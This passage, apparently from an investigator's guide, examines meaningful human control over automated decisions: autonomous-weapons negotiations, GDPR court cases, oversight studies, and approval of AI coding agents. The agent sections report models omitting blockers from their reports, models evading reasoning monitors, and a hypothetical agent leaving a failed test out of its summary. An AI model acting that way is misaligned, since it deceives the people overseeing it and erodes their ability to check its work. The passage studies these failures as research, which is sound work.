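The International Committee of the Red Cross's delegate told the experts that the laws of war don't necessarily require direct control over a weapon, but do require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The delegate also insisted that all the listed measures are necessary, whereas Israel's and Australia's delegates regarded them as examples from which a state could choose what the circumstances require.

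In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for a treaty and asked for two additions, one of which was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

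The other addition would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC contrasts these with a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry troops and then returns. A commander might correctly judge the bus a lawful target in the morning, and the weapon might destroy it in the afternoon with schoolchildren on board. A tank is much less likely to become civilian between the decision and the strike.

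This proposal is a practical answer to the dispute over activation. It restricts advance decisions to targets whose status changes slowly, so people need fewer chances to intervene. They still need some, because a tank's crew can surrender, civilians can walk up to a tank, and the launcher could mistake a tractor for a tank.

### The November Review Conference

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. On the third day, the ICRC urged them to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force", a phrase that no longer appeared in the experts' text.

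The talks ended on Saturday 21 November with a pledge to hold further discussions and develop new rules within two years, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report. The agreement leaves open whether those rules will be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 countries in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

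The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the agreement a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws said it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a stricter definition of control. Some observers and former military officers think states should be ready to consider separate negotiations. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could require states to identify who can stop an attack and how, but it would bind only the countries that joined. The large arms producers that resisted binding rules in Geneva would probably stay out.

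## How courts and laws test for real human involvement

Judges can't leave the word "control" vague, as diplomats can, because they have to decide whether an organisation treated a particular person lawfully. In Europe, that can depend on whether a machine alone refused her a loan or fired her. Courts have therefore had to work out what a person must do for a decision to count as partly human.

### The word "solely"

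The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal information since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

In effect, this is a ban with three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human intervene, give her side and contest the result. She is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

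Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a firm may be tempted to avoid it by adding a person who changes nothing. At two minutes a case, one clerk can sign about 200 refusals a day. Paying the clerk costs much less than explaining the program to every applicant and reconsidering the refusals they contest.

Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require human involvement to be more than symbolic, as Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Dutch rulings below. The involvement must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Competence is harder to fake than authority, which a firm can grant in a job description.

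### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some she believed was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

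The regional data protection commissioner refused to act against SCHUFA. OQ went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether producing the score was already an automated decision.

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply:

- There is a decision. The court read the word broadly enough to include calculating someone's creditworthiness.
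- The decision rests solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that a computer produced the score.
- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

The judges concluded that when a score plays "a determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself a decision. They were worried about a gap in the law: if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ an explanation, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

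The ruling makes a nominal reviewer at the bank much less useful to the companies. A loan officer who signs the refusal acts after the score has been produced, so her signature doesn't make the score any less automated. To escape the ruling, the companies would have to show that the score did not largely determine the bank's decision.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders use scores. In another case, if a lender could show that it approved a third of the applicants with low scores, a court might well find that its staff were making the decisions.

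The ruling moves the legal decision from the bank to SCHUFA, but a bank usually picks the score below which it refuses people, and it could pick a lower one. SCHUFA controlled how it calculated OQ's score, but that doesn't mean it controlled how many people with such a score got loans.

The benefit office both runs the program and employs the clerk, so a court would not have to close a legal gap between two companies. An applicant could still argue that the program's mark for refusal plays a determining role, and she would have a good case if clerks signed refusals for nearly every application it marked.

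The CJEU considered explanations again in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to a court or regulator, which would weigh her interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

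### What the reviewers at Uber had done

SCHUFA left open what a human reviewer has to do. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed this question on 4 April 2023, in three linked judgments about the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers worked in London and had the support of the App Drivers & Couriers Union.

One of the cases concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, software checked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of an "operational risk team" then made the final decision. Uber's protocols required them to look at facts beyond what the software reported.

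On paper, this process looks better than the benefit office's, with two reviewers and a written duty to investigate. EU Law Analysis (2021) reports that Uber had relied on the same team before the lower court in 2021, and that court accepted the argument. The appeal court overturned the finding for three of the four drivers.

| | Drivers 1, 2 and 4 | Driver 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What Uber's message said about the alleged fraud | Nothing specific | What the driver had done |
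| Contact before Uber closed the account | No evidence of any | A personal interview |
| Uber's account of what the reviewers contributed | Too little explanation | The interview made real involvement plausible |
| Result | Solely automated, so Uber broke Article 22 | Not solely automated |

Turner (2023) quotes the court's view that Uber's human reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act". The judges found that Uber had not explained how its reviewers influenced the outcome, although it knew what they had done. They did not find that the reviewers had ignored the files. A company that wants a court to recognize human involvement therefore has to keep evidence of it.

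The interview was sensible evidence, since a driver can give a reviewer information the software lacks, such as the reason for a strange route. But it doesn't prove that the reviewer could have been persuaded. An employee may hold an interview after making up her mind, and a company that has read the judgment could add a five-minute phone call to every case. Files in which reviewers cleared drivers the software had flagged would be more convincing, and the company's override rate would also help.

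The other two cases were about drivers' access to information. Ola's drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and how the company allocated rides. According to Metikoš, the court largely granted the requests. The companies had to disclose the main factors and their relative weight, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. They could withhold some details to protect trade secrets, but not everything.

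The court also held that drivers have this right only when a decision is fully automated. Metikoš criticises this limit. In many cases a human makes the final decision but an algorithm plays a crucial part, and the person affected may need an explanation just as much. Austria's data protection authority had granted one in such a case in 2020. Under the Dutch court's interpretation, driver 3 had no right to learn about the software's logic because a human was involved in the decision. If the software had misled the reviewer, the driver would have had more trouble finding out.

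Uber did not fully comply. A further ruling in October 2023 cost the company €584,000 in penalties, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### The 2026 fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. The French regulator, CNIL, worked on the case, and its notice *Automated decisions* (2026) reports a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber's system temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud and when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings.

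Uber denies that it ever automated permanent removals and says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also considers the fine disproportionate, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, so no court has yet settled the facts.

The disagreement over permanent removals should be easier to resolve than the one in 2023, when the Amsterdam judges had to assess the quality of a review. Here the parties disagree about whether a review took place, which Uber's records ought to show. A suspended driver loses income as soon as the account closes, so a careful review that restores the account a week later can't prevent that loss.

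Drivers are now challenging decisions that Uber makes continuously. The writ in a Dutch class action, Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, argues that Article 22 also covers the software that sets the driver's pay for each ride and selects which driver is offered it. These are only claims so far. If a court accepts them, Uber could hardly comply by hiring reviewers, because they could not review every ride offer before it goes out.

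### Britain writes the test into law

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, which have applied since February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

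The Act also now lets organisations in Britain make most significant decisions automatically, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Because full automation is usually lawful, firms have less reason to pretend that a human reviewed a decision. They still have some reason to do so, because meaningful human involvement would exempt them from the safeguards.

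The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said in its guidance on AI and data protection that reviewers should weigh up and interpret the machine's recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. They also need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. This guidance is older than the Act, and the regulator announced in 2025 that it would write new guidance on automated decisions, so an organisation should check for the latest version.

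The benefit clerk fails this test because the clerk has only a score and two minutes for each case. The office would therefore have to treat its refusals as automated and offer applicants the safeguards. The safeguards might help applicants more than the clerk does, because an applicant who can comment on the decision can point out that someone mistyped her income.

The outcome of a case like OQ's is less clear. British courts may take SCHUFA into account but are not bound by it. A lender could argue that its loan officer was meaningfully involved in the refusal, even though nobody was involved in producing the score.

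### A duty to design for oversight

Article 22 and its British replacement apply to decisions about individuals. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. High-risk uses include assessing people for public benefits, credit and jobs.

The company that supplies a system must make it possible for the overseer to:

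- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Another article requires the organisation using the system to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

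Article 14's list resembles the questions an investigator would ask about a cockpit. It requires more than giving the clerk the right to sign, because a supplier who gave her only a score would struggle to explain how she could interpret it. But Article 14 doesn't set a minimum review time or say what share of errors the overseer must catch. A supplier could also cover automation bias in a training video, which would make the clerk aware of it but no better at spotting a wrong refusal.

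Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight of individual outputs from two other layers of oversight. Developers can watch for patterns across many cases and redesign the system, and compliance officers can enforce legal duties. In the benefit office, a developer or compliance officer might discover that the program goes wrong whenever an applicant has two part-time jobs, which a clerk who sees one case at a time would probably miss.

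Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. These dates are worth checking against the current text of the Act, since legislators have already moved them once. For now, a rejected applicant has to rely on Article 22.

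### The case against requiring a human

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks such laws may do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required that a person be free to overrule the machine, and others required "meaningful" human input.

Green makes two objections to policies that require human oversight of algorithms. The first is that people mostly cannot do the oversight required. They tend to follow wrong advice and override good advice, and neither explanations nor training has reliably solved this. The second is that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The agency and its supplier then escape responsibility for their own choices, and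 the front-line worker may become what researchers call a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system she didn't control.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a score predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, even though the company that produced it kept its method secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and based its decision partly on judges' freedom to disagree with the score. But a judge who doesn't know how the company calculated the score has little basis for deciding when to disagree.

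An experiment supports Green's concern about legitimacy. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people chose whether to take predictions from an algorithm or from another person. They were 7 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its answers. But they were less likely to intervene when its answers were furthest from the truth, and their adjustments made the results less accurate overall. The participants did a prediction task online, so the result may not hold for professionals who know their field.

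### Screeners who caught wrong scores

Some of the best evidence that oversight can work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls to report that a child may be at risk, a screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, a program has shown the screener a score from 1 to 20, based on the family's administrative records. The county investigates reports with the highest scores by default, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

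A technical fault made the program miscalculate some inputs, so it sometimes showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova worked out the scores it should have shown and compared them with the screeners' decisions in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). The screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when disagreeing required a supervisor's approval.

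The fault created something close to a planted-error test, but with real families and without a researcher choosing the errors. The screeners had not simply ignored the program, because their decisions had changed after the county introduced it. So Green's first objection can't be true of all oversight. But the study doesn't show that screeners caught every wrong score, and they were well placed to notice miscalculated inputs because they had heard the caller and could look up the family's records. They would have had a harder time if the records themselves had been wrong.

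*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) later analysed four years of decisions in the same county and found another benefit. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been 20 per cent. With the screeners' decisions, it was 9 per cent. In interviews, the screeners said they looked at the family's whole situation and allowed for things the algorithm missed. The effect on accuracy was less clear and depends on what counts as a correct decision. A screener may care most about whether a child is in danger today, whereas the program predicts whether the county will later remove the child from home.

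*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami and colleagues, 2022), based on interviews with screeners and observations of their work, found that pressure from the organisation also affected how much they relied on the score. An agency could therefore weaken this oversight without changing the software or anyone's formal authority.

The screeners' success fits Sterz and colleagues' account of effective oversight, as summarised in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025). On this account, an overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own conduct (which exhaustion can weaken) and the motivation to do the job properly. Laws usually deal with the means and sometimes with knowledge, but much less with tiredness and motivation, which depend on how an employer organises the work.

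Workshops run by Faas and colleagues show how a legal requirement can create a poor job for the person doing the checking. The researchers told psychologists and computer scientists that university rules required a person to check an AI's grading, and gave them 20 minutes for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on answers where they expected the AI to be wrong. The researchers studied participants' experience and didn't count the errors they caught, so the workshops don't show that selective checking works better.

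None of this evidence addresses Green's second objection. The screeners could correct a score, but they hadn't decided whether to use the program, what it would predict or what score would make an investigation the default. Green would put more of the burden on the people who make those choices. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

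Agencies could follow this proposal and still keep human review. The benefit office would have to test whether its clerks catch known errors before relying on them, and the manager would have to defend the threshold of 60 in public. If the clerks caught few, the office could give them the full file and more time, or stop claiming that they check the program's decisions.

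## Approving AI agents and judging AI with AI help

A developer who uses an AI agent to write software has a job rather like the benefit clerk's, but with more varied cases. An AI agent is a model that plans a task and carries it out over many steps, for example by reading files, running commands and editing code. The developer may ask for a small improvement and get back a change to 14 files an hour later. Her control over that change depends largely on when the agent has to wait for her approval.

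### Three ways to supervise an agent

A person supervising an AI agent can make it ask before every action, as at level five on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which lets her block any single command. But a command seldom shows what plan it belongs to, so she may control the execution closely and still leave the governance to the agent, for example by approving forty sensible steps towards a bad solution.

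She can instead let the agent run and interrupt when something looks wrong. Interrupting lets her change the whole approach, including the goal, but it works only while she is watching and can't undo a deletion that took two seconds.

Or she can leave the agent alone and review the result. She then has time to read the finished code and can reject it before anyone uses it. But she can't undo anything the agent did while working, such as sending an email or copying data to a public site. She also doesn't see the solutions it passed over.

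The agent often helps decide when the developer gets involved. OpenAI says that in Codex, the company's coding agent, its GPT-6 Astra model can ask a question and carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If nobody replies, the model proceeds on its own assumptions where appropriate, but it waits for an answer on "consequential decisions". The model has to judge which decisions are consequential, and that upstream judgment determines which ones wait for the developer. Even a developer who answers every question carefully has no say in a choice that the model treated as routine.

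People who use agents don't all mean the same thing by "human control". *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compared two new Reddit communities. In one, where people ran agents on their own computers, control mostly meant permissions and limits on what an agent could do. Members of the other, which discussed a social network for agents, were more concerned with whether to trust an agent's posts and who was responsible for them. An investigator who hears that an agent is "under human control" should therefore ask which actions a person can block, and when.

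### Approval rates

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared how new and experienced users supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. According to the news site The Decoder, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of the agent's turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when needed.

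That may be right, but Anthropic points out that Claude Code asks for manual approval by default, so some of the change may be people adjusting a setting to suit their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been keener on agents from the start. The interruption rate, like an override rate, doesn't measure whether the interruptions were justified or came in time.

A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users approve 97 per cent of requests to run an action but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits. Users may reject a plan simply because they have changed their minds, but the gap suggests that they exercise more judgement over an approach than over a single command.

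Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users have at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. A company whose policy requires a person to approve every command has good reason to check its developers' settings.

Anthropic also ran a planted-error test. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

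Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classes as dangerous. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0 per cent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so having both review every command would have raised the catch rate to 89.6 per cent.

Developers might do better than this on their own systems, since the testers were working on other people's code and had nothing to lose, but a less obvious danger would probably have got past even more of them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that work for hours without a person, and it doesn't report what share of safe commands the check blocked in this test. The developer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests wear people out, but points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have gone ahead.

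Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

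Auto mode gives part of the developer's control to whoever writes the rules for the check. In one case at Anthropic, somebody asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative powers. The check detected the mismatch, but a tired person might have approved the role. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. The developer then takes over when the work is already going badly, like a pilot whose autopilot has reached its limit. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

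### Obstacles missing from the report

A developer who reviews only the result relies heavily on the agent's account of its work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the new models more often left out an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the models, covers this under the heading "Blocker Deception". The models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the other alignment tests.

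Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to update prices from a supplier's file. The file is missing, so the agent reuses last month's prices and reports that the update is complete. The owner can still reject the work, and she may have all afternoon to check it. But the prices look plausible, so she has no reason to look for the file. She has lost observability while keeping her authority and her means of stopping the agent. More time won't help much unless she has evidence from outside the agent's summary, such as a record of the commands that failed.

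Reading the full record of a long session takes a lot of work, so companies also use AI models to monitor agents' actions and written reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) highlights OpenAI's finding that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage, at least for now.

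Two tests can't establish how often agents leave out obstacles in everyday work. OpenAI says instructions it added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions. If so, the people at OpenAI who write those instructions have some control over how much a developer learns about her own project.

### Judging AI output with AI help

AI companies also need people to judge what their models produce. They use these judgments to train models, by rewarding the outputs that people rate highly, or to decide whether a model is safe to release. Judging gets harder as the outputs get longer and more technical, so researchers have tried giving the judges an AI assistant, or letting an AI decide the cases where its confidence is highest. They call this scalable oversight or, at Google DeepMind, amplified oversight.

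Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested both ideas at Google DeepMind. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. The researchers built an AI judge that searched the web for evidence. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. If 62 per cent or fewer of the runs agreed, people judged the sentence instead.

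| Who judged the sentences | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| The AI | 87.7% |
| The AI where it was confident, and people elsewhere | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

People decided only 280 of the sentences, about 15 per cent. On these, their majority vote was right 71.3 per cent of the time, and the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time. The AI alone would have made about 236 mistakes. People removed about 31 of them, or about 68 when they had the evidence. About 125 of the 236 were in sentences where the AI was confident, so nobody would check them with this threshold.

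The kind of help mattered a lot. Jain and colleagues showed separate groups different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. People who saw its reasoning and verdict did better than unaided people when the AI was right, and worse when it was wrong. People who saw only search results and quotations also improved when the AI was right, from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent, but did no worse when it was wrong. Like the laboratory staff who used the critiquing program, this second group had to reach their own conclusions.

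The score of 91.3 per cent may slightly overstate how well the method works. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, and people from the earlier rounds could take part in the final one, so some of the gain may have come from practice. In a later round, people with more practice judged 82.7 per cent of all the sentences correctly without help. On the uncertain sentences, seeing the evidence no longer improved their results, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made their results worse.

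*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also reports a small gain from combining human and AI judgements, only 0.4 percentage points over the AI's own accuracy. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9 per cent of items, which left little room for improvement.

### Whose judgement it is

A joint verdict can improve while the person contributes less to it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had 416 people judge 3,957 items, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. They chose tasks that current models find hard and took the most common answer from three people. One assistant, built on Gemini, split each task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. For every 1,000 items, the results work out roughly as follows:

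| | People alone | People with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, where Gemini alone was right (634 items) | 493 | 565 |
| Correct, where Gemini alone was wrong (366 items) | 132 | 80 |
| Correct in total | 625 | 645 |

People with the assistant got 52 fewer answers right where Gemini was wrong, the cases in which a company most needs a person. A company that looked only at the total would miss this drop and conclude that the assistant had improved its human oversight. On one set of questions, the assistant had already filled in 96 per cent of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers. A different assistant, which offered up to three possible answers, was associated with a similar drop. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational and don't prove that the assistants caused the change.

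It is doubtful that all 645 correct verdicts are human judgements. A person gave each one and was free to answer differently, but the same is true of the clerk's signatures. A researcher could learn more by changing the assistant's answer and keeping the evidence the same. If the person's verdict changes too, the assistant largely determined it. If it doesn't, the verdict is more plausibly her own, though an assistant that picks the quotations still has some influence.

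A good reply to this worry is that checking a model is meant to catch harmful behaviour, so a joint verdict that catches 90 dangerous models in 100 protects people better than a purely human one that catches 70. The human verdict would miss 20 more dangerous models, and it would be little comfort to anyone harmed by them that a human had made the mistake unaided.

The reply is convincing when a question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on what people want, such as whether a quotation is accurate, but less so when the question is what people value. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition the better judges of their own preferences, and that an AI can't work out what they want in an entirely new situation without consulting them. They also worry that future AI judges might sabotage the ratings.

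Even for plain detection, a judge who makes different mistakes is useful. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of Gemini and Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, correlated at 0.60 with each other but only 0.41 with people's errors. If people start to follow an assistant, their mistakes become more like its mistakes, and a company won't notice this from the overall score. It can track the change by having people judge a sample of cases without help, and by separately counting how many of the AI's mistakes they catch with help. Without these figures, a company that says its staff reviewed the model's outputs is claiming only that they had authority over those outputs, not that they caught the mistakes.

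### Teams of agents

Developers also run several agents as a team, which adds another place for a problem to go unnoticed. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to single Claude models and to teams of nine. In one job, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. In the teams, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a coder agent.

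The teams' programs missed more sick patients. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, a team's program caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the two weakest. But on another job, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting readers, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a company can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different job.

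Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Psychologists first studied it in bystanders at emergencies. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on patient data, to discover that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap in the sepsis job. They explained the gap less well for the news recommender. The researchers did not control which runs included a full test, so the 84 per cent is evidence of a strong association but does not prove that these behaviours caused the gap.

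Several obvious remedies did not work reliably, including a group chat and having agents review one another's code. Naming one of the coders as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the complete program and could change any file. Across the models, this arrangement raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. When the manager also wrote a document of safety requirements, the gain was about 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable.

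All the team members were versions of the AI model Claude, so the study is only indirect evidence about teams that include people. "Responsibility" here means an assigned duty, since an agent can't answer for a missed diagnosis as a doctor can. But the lead's position is a useful comparison for a person in charge of several agents. The lead had authority and could also run the whole program and repair any part of it, while a human "safety owner" who receives eight summaries has only the authority.

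The researchers also tried telling the coders to report any safety concern to the manager, who would decide what to do. This did not reliably close the gap, perhaps because coders who never ran the whole program had little to report. Many companies would first try something similar, telling their agents to refer concerns to a person. That could fail in the same way, although a good human manager might ask questions that the AI manager did not.

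### An approved change that causes an outage

Suppose Lena, a developer at an online booking service for clinics, asks a coding agent to make the appointments page load faster. The agent works for 50 minutes and proposes changes to 14 files. One line adds a database index, which speeds up searches much as a book's index does. Lena reads the agent's summary, skims the code and approves the changes.

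The company's deployment system puts the change live at once. The database accepts no new bookings while it builds the index. The build took a second on the small test database but takes 35 minutes on the real one, and during that time clinics across the country can't book anyone. One extra word in the command would have let bookings continue.

The company may well report that "the developer and her AI assistant did not anticipate the effect on bookings". An investigator can do better by naming the decision (to run this command on the live database during working hours) and working out who controlled it.

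| Point | Who or what acted | What they had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Lena asked for a faster page | Complaints from clinics |
| Setting the rules | The head of engineering had approved changes go live at once | Experience of earlier outages |
| Generating options | The agent proposed an index and wrote the command | Tests on the small database only |
| Choosing | Lena approved the change | The code, and a summary saying that all tests had passed |
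| Carrying out | The deployment system ran the command | Lena's approval |
| Stopping | The engineer on call cancelled nothing for 35 minutes | An alert that bookings had stopped, but not why |

She then looks at the session log, which records that the agent tried to time the command on a full-size copy of the database but didn't have permission. The summary left this out. Lena has approved 58 of the agent's last 60 changes, but that alone is weak evidence of how carefully she reads them.

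Before she approved, Lena could see the line, ask the agent for a different command or reject the change. She also had time, because nobody needed the faster page that day. Her control depended on whether she could recognise the danger. If she knew databases well, she had real control, though the summary made that control harder to use. If she was a web designer whom the company had told to approve whatever the agent produced, she had control over the outage in name only. After she approved, only the engineer on call could have stopped the command, and only after finding it.

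Approving every action would probably not have helped her. She would have seen the line among a hundred or so requests, and Anthropic's testers caught very little by that stage. She would also have had no obvious reason to interrupt the agent, since it seemed to be doing well. An automated check might have passed the line too, because writing it into a file was harmless until the deployment system ran it. Her best chance would have been to review a plan. "Add an index to the appointments table" is short enough that an experienced developer would read it and ask how long it will take.

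The investigator can test how much the missing sentence mattered. She could put similar commands into old changes and ask 20 of Lena's colleagues to review them. Ten would get a summary like Lena's, and the other ten would get one that mentions the failed attempt at a full-size test. If two people in the first group catch the fault and eight in the second do, what the agent left out probably mattered more than Lena's diligence.

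She should also imagine changing only the company's rule. If every database change had to run on a full-size copy before going live, the delay would have shown up in that test, whoever approved the code. The head of engineering could have made that rule months earlier, without understanding this change or hearing about the obstacle from the agent.

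## Comparing control with blame

Lena approved the change that stopped clinics taking bookings, so her employer may well make her answer for the outage. The head of engineering, who set the rules for putting changes live, may never have to explain anything. Before writing up a case like this, an investigator should add a column to her map of what each party controlled, showing how each has been held to account, such as through a criminal charge, a lost job or an awkward interview with a customer.

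Suppose the refused applicant complains, and the benefit office gives the clerk a written warning for a mistake she couldn't have spotted. Nobody questions or blames the manager, who decided that clerks should see only the score and spend two minutes on it. The investigator should report both mismatches between control and blame, even if everyone followed the rules.

Some mismatches are reasonable. A delivery company pays when its driver knocks down a fence, partly because the fence's owner needs someone who has the money to pay. A ship's captain answers for what the crew do while she is asleep, but she accepted this when she took command, and she can train and discipline them. The investigator should therefore ask why the office holds the clerk responsible. If the only reason anyone can give is that her name was on the letter, the office should either give her more control or stop blaming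 her.

### The moral crumple zone

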